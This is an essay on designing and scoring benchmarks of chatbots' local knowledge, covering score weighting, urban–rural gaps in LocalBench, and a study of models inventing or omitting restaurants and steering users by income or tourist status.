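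The three dimensions may be separate abilities, so that a high score on one reveals little about the others and leaving one out changes what the combined score measures. In that case data can't settle the weights, because they depend on what the user cares about. A tester can check how closely the three scores correlate across many models, and weak correlations would suggest separate abilities. There is already some reason to expect this, since the linguist in Uzor and colleagues' study rated the models' Igbo far higher than their knowledge of Igbo customs.

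Equal weights don't guarantee equal influence. If chatbots' specificity scores range from 2 to 9 and their depth scores only from 4 to 5, specificity will decide almost every ranking. A tester can rescale the scores so that both sets vary equally, but then a chatbot's total depends on which other chatbots were in the test. Rescaling can also magnify noise, since a narrow range of depth scores may reflect little more than rater error.

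An average also hides the individual scores. A 7.0 could mean 9, 2 and 10, like the towpath answer, or 7 on everything. A reader who has all three scores can calculate any average. So it makes sense to publish all three, along with the number of dangerous answers, and to add a total only for a particular kind of user, with the weights stated. A newcomer might put most of the weight on appropriateness, and a novelist researching Sedgewater might put it on depth.

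### Gaps that cancel out

Averaging over places hides differences too. In their follow-up to LocalBench, Gao and Thebault-Spieker found that models did better on urban areas than on rural ones when the questions came from news, but worse on urban areas when the questions came from social media. Overall, models did better on informal posts than on professionally edited news.

The study's abstract gives the direction of these gaps but not their size. The invented percentages below follow the same pattern.

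| Source of questions | Urban | Rural | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Social media | 45% | 65% | 55% |
| Average | 52.5% | 52.5% | 52.5% |

A rural resident who asked about the county board would get much worse answers than a city resident, while one who asked about local gossip might get better ones. Someone who saw only the bottom row would miss these differences and conclude that the model served urban and rural areas equally well.

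Gao and Thebault-Spieker describe the rural problem as a "poverty of data" and the urban one as a "poverty of precision". They attribute the urban penalty to the slang and complicated conversations of dense areas. The news result is plausible because big cities get more coverage. The explanation for social media is less certain, because LocalBench's questions made sense without the original thread, so a model didn't need to follow any slang to answer them. If the newer questions also make sense on their own, urban questions may just be harder. For example, a forum for a city of two million might discuss a single junction, while one for a small county might discuss the county fair. Asking residents the same questions would show whether the urban ones are harder for people as well.

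The mix of questions can also create a gap between urban and rural scores even when a model answers each type of question equally well for both groups. LocalBench has 6,823 questions about urban counties and 3,793 about rural ones, but the same number of census questions for each group. If half of the census questions in each group are numerical, numerical questions make up 15% of the urban total and 27% of the rural total. If a model got 12.8% of the numerical questions and 52.5% of the others right in both groups, which are Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall results, it would score 46.6% on urban counties and 41.8% on rural ones. A fair comparison has to use the same mix of questions for both groups or report each type separately.

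### Restaurants that models leave out

*Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities*, by Chen, Weng and Moro, gives an example of two scores that shouldn't be combined: how often models name restaurants that don't exist, and how many real restaurants they never mention.

Chen and colleagues asked five models for ten restaurants near each of 304 neighbourhoods in Boston, New York, Chicago, Houston and San Francisco. Each prompt described an imaginary user by age, sex, household income and residential status, which ranged from local resident to tourist. Combining these characteristics produced 320 users per neighbourhood. In a second experiment, each prompt included a list of 100 real food venues within 5 km, and the model had to choose ten of them. The two experiments took nearly a million queries.

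| Measure | Free choice | Choice from 100 real venues |
|---|---|---|
| Names with no match in the database | 31.1% | 0.0% |
| Real venues never recommended | 94.2% | 41.5% |

The list eliminated invented restaurants but left more than two fifths of the real ones unmentioned. A developer who tracked a single error score would see a big improvement and might not notice the omissions.

The 94.2% figure is less striking than it looks because a circle with a radius of 5 km covers more ground than Manhattan, and a model could name at most 3,200 venues for 320 users. The 41.5% figure is better evidence of selective attention, since ten random choices per user would almost certainly have included every venue on the list at least once.

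Venues with many Yelp reviews were more likely to appear, as were busier and more expensive ones. Yelp ratings mattered far less, with a coefficient of 0.023 compared with 0.330 for the number of reviews. The models therefore seem to choose places more by how much people write about them than by how highly people rate them. However, these factors together explain only a small part of the choices (pseudo-R² of 0.048).

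The models also tended to omit the same venues. All five ignored the same 18.8% of the listed venues, compared with an expected 2.0% if they had chosen independently. Some of this is reasonable, because the lists included cafés and fast-food outlets and the system prompt called the model a restaurant recommendation assistant. In a simulation where a tenth of dining decisions followed the models' suggestions, the average independent restaurant gained about $14,300 a year, while the average McDonald's lost about $42,400. A resident might well call that good local advice, though it would be less helpful to someone who needs a cheap meal.

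Web search didn't stop GPT-6 Luna from inventing names or leaving out venues. It significantly reduced the invented names in only two of the five cities, and the share of venues the model left out rose in three.

The averages depend on which models are included. In the July 2026 version of the study, which tested three models, 47.5% of listed venues never appeared, compared with 41.5% in the November version, which tested five. In the free-choice experiment, 23.5% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's names had no match. If all five models count equally, the overall average of 31.1% implies about 41% for Llama 3.3.

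They also depend on what the researchers count. The 31.1% is a share of *distinct* names, so it doesn't show how often a user would see an invented restaurant. Suppose ten users each got the same nine real restaurants and a different invented one. Ten of the 19 distinct names (53%) would be invented, but only 10% of the recommendations would be. The share of recommendations matters more to someone choosing a restaurant.

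### What richer users and tourists get

The fixed lists also let Chen and colleagues compare what different users received, since everyone in a neighbourhood could have been sent to the same 100 places. Venues suggested to users with household incomes above $200,000 had 36.8% fewer visits and cost 116.8% more per average transaction than those suggested to users with incomes below $25,000. Tourists were sent to more expensive, less visited and more distant places than locals with the same income, although their customers came from a wider mix of income groups.

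Some of this may be good advice, because people with more money can afford expensive restaurants and a tourist may want a special meal. To separate affordability from assumptions about taste, Chen and colleagues repeated the test, giving every user in a city the same budget, from $35 to $45 per person. Eight of the 13 statistically significant differences remained significant. The places suggested to the richest users still cost $13.30 more per transaction than those suggested to the poorest.

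This suggests that the model stereotypes what rich people like, much as a neighbourhood's name can affect a model's safety rating. But the budget test used only GPT-4o-mini, an old model. The prompts also gave every user's income, which encourages a model to use it, and few real users would mention their income when asking for a restaurant.

Comparing the answers given to tourists and locals is especially useful in a test of localness. A tester in Sedgewater could ask where to buy bread, once as a resident and once as a visitor, with the same budget and time. If the chatbot mentioned the bakery on Mill Lane only to the resident, it would be able to give the local answer but would fail to give it to the visitor, who needed it most. Averaging the two scores would hide this failure.

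### Which places get into the sample

No formula can correct for places that a test leaves out. Axios' *Study finds ChatGPT reflects stereotypes of U.S. cities and countries* (2026) describes a comparison of 91 American cities with populations over 250,000, so a town the size of Sedgewater could not appear in it. Chen and colleagues warn that their five cities, which have dense restaurant scenes, may not represent smaller cities.

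LocalBench covers much smaller places, but its sample is also skewed. For the census questions, Gao and colleagues drew equally on urban, suburban and rural counties, but only on those with complete data. Small counties are more likely to have gaps in their statistics, so this rule probably removed many of the places about which least is known. The questions from Reddit and local news had no such quota, and 55% of them concern urban counties, 25% suburban and 20% rural, though the paper calls this distribution balanced.

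The labels also need care because their meanings vary between studies. Gao and colleagues grouped counties using the US Department of Agriculture's Rural-Urban Continuum Codes, which class the suburbs of large cities as metropolitan. Their "urban" group therefore includes these suburbs, while their "suburban" group consists of counties outside metropolitan areas. The Census Bureau's definition can count a compact town of 5,000 people as urban, so Sedgewater might be urban in one study and rural in another.

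Choosing venues within a place raises similar problems. The trade site PPC Land reports that ChatGPT and Gemini missed 85.6% of 4,776 food venues in Bali. The researchers built their list from Google Places, which returns at most 20 results per search. Whenever a search returned 20, they split the area into four and searched again, because otherwise the list would have missed venues in the areas that have the most. But Google Places is also a major source for the chatbots in the test. A food stall missing from Google would probably be missing from both the list and the answers, so the true share of missed venues could be higher.

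### Weighting by resident, by question or by place

Once the sample is fixed, the tester has to decide how much each place counts. Suppose a region has one city of 800,000 people and nine towns with 200,000 between them. This matches the national split in the 2020 Census, which *Rural Commute Patterns* (2026) gives as 80.0% urban and 20.0% rural. The test has 600 questions about the city and 400 about the towns. One chatbot answers 70% of the city questions and 30% of the town questions correctly, while another answers 50% and 56%.

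| Weighting | City's share of the score | City specialist | Even performer |
|---|---|---|---|
| By resident | 80% | 62.0% | 51.2% |
| By question | 60% | 54.0% | 52.4% |
| By place | 10% | 34.0% | 55.4% |

The city specialist leads by almost 11 points in the first row and trails by more than 21 in the last, even though both chatbots' answers stay the same throughout.

Weighting by resident suits a developer who wants to know how often a typical person will get a good answer. It assumes that people ask about the place where they live, but travellers and people about to move ask about other places. Records of real questions would be a better guide if the developer had them. Weighting by place suits a public body that has promised every town a usable service. Weighting by question is the easiest because it requires no decision, but the result depends on how many threads or articles the tester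 happened to find.

Existing studies can contain such weights even if nobody chose them. If every neighbourhood counts equally in the restaurant study, Houston's 88 neighbourhoods have more influence than New York's 71, although New York has more than half of the five cities' residents.

Weighting places by statistical precision can also favor those with larger populations. *Two Americas of Well-Being* (2025), which compares happiness and life satisfaction across American counties using social media posts, gives less weight to counties with noisier estimates. This is sensible, but the weights correlate with the logarithm of population at 0.70 for life satisfaction and 0.75 for happiness. A localness test that used this weighting would count small towns less because it had fewer questions about them.

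Giving small places equal weight is fairer to them, but their individual scores will be unreliable. LocalBench has about 28 questions per county on average, so for a model that gets half of them right, the 95% interval for a single county extends about 18 points in each direction. The research organisation NORC (2026) notes that sample surveys alone can't provide reliable answers for some rural communities and local areas. It recommends small area estimation, which typically combines a place's own data with information from other sources and similar places. In a localness test, though, using data from similar river towns would pull Sedgewater's score towards theirs, and could hide that a chatbot knew those towns well and Sedgewater hardly at all. Adding more questions about Sedgewater would be better, provided enough residents were willing to write and check them.
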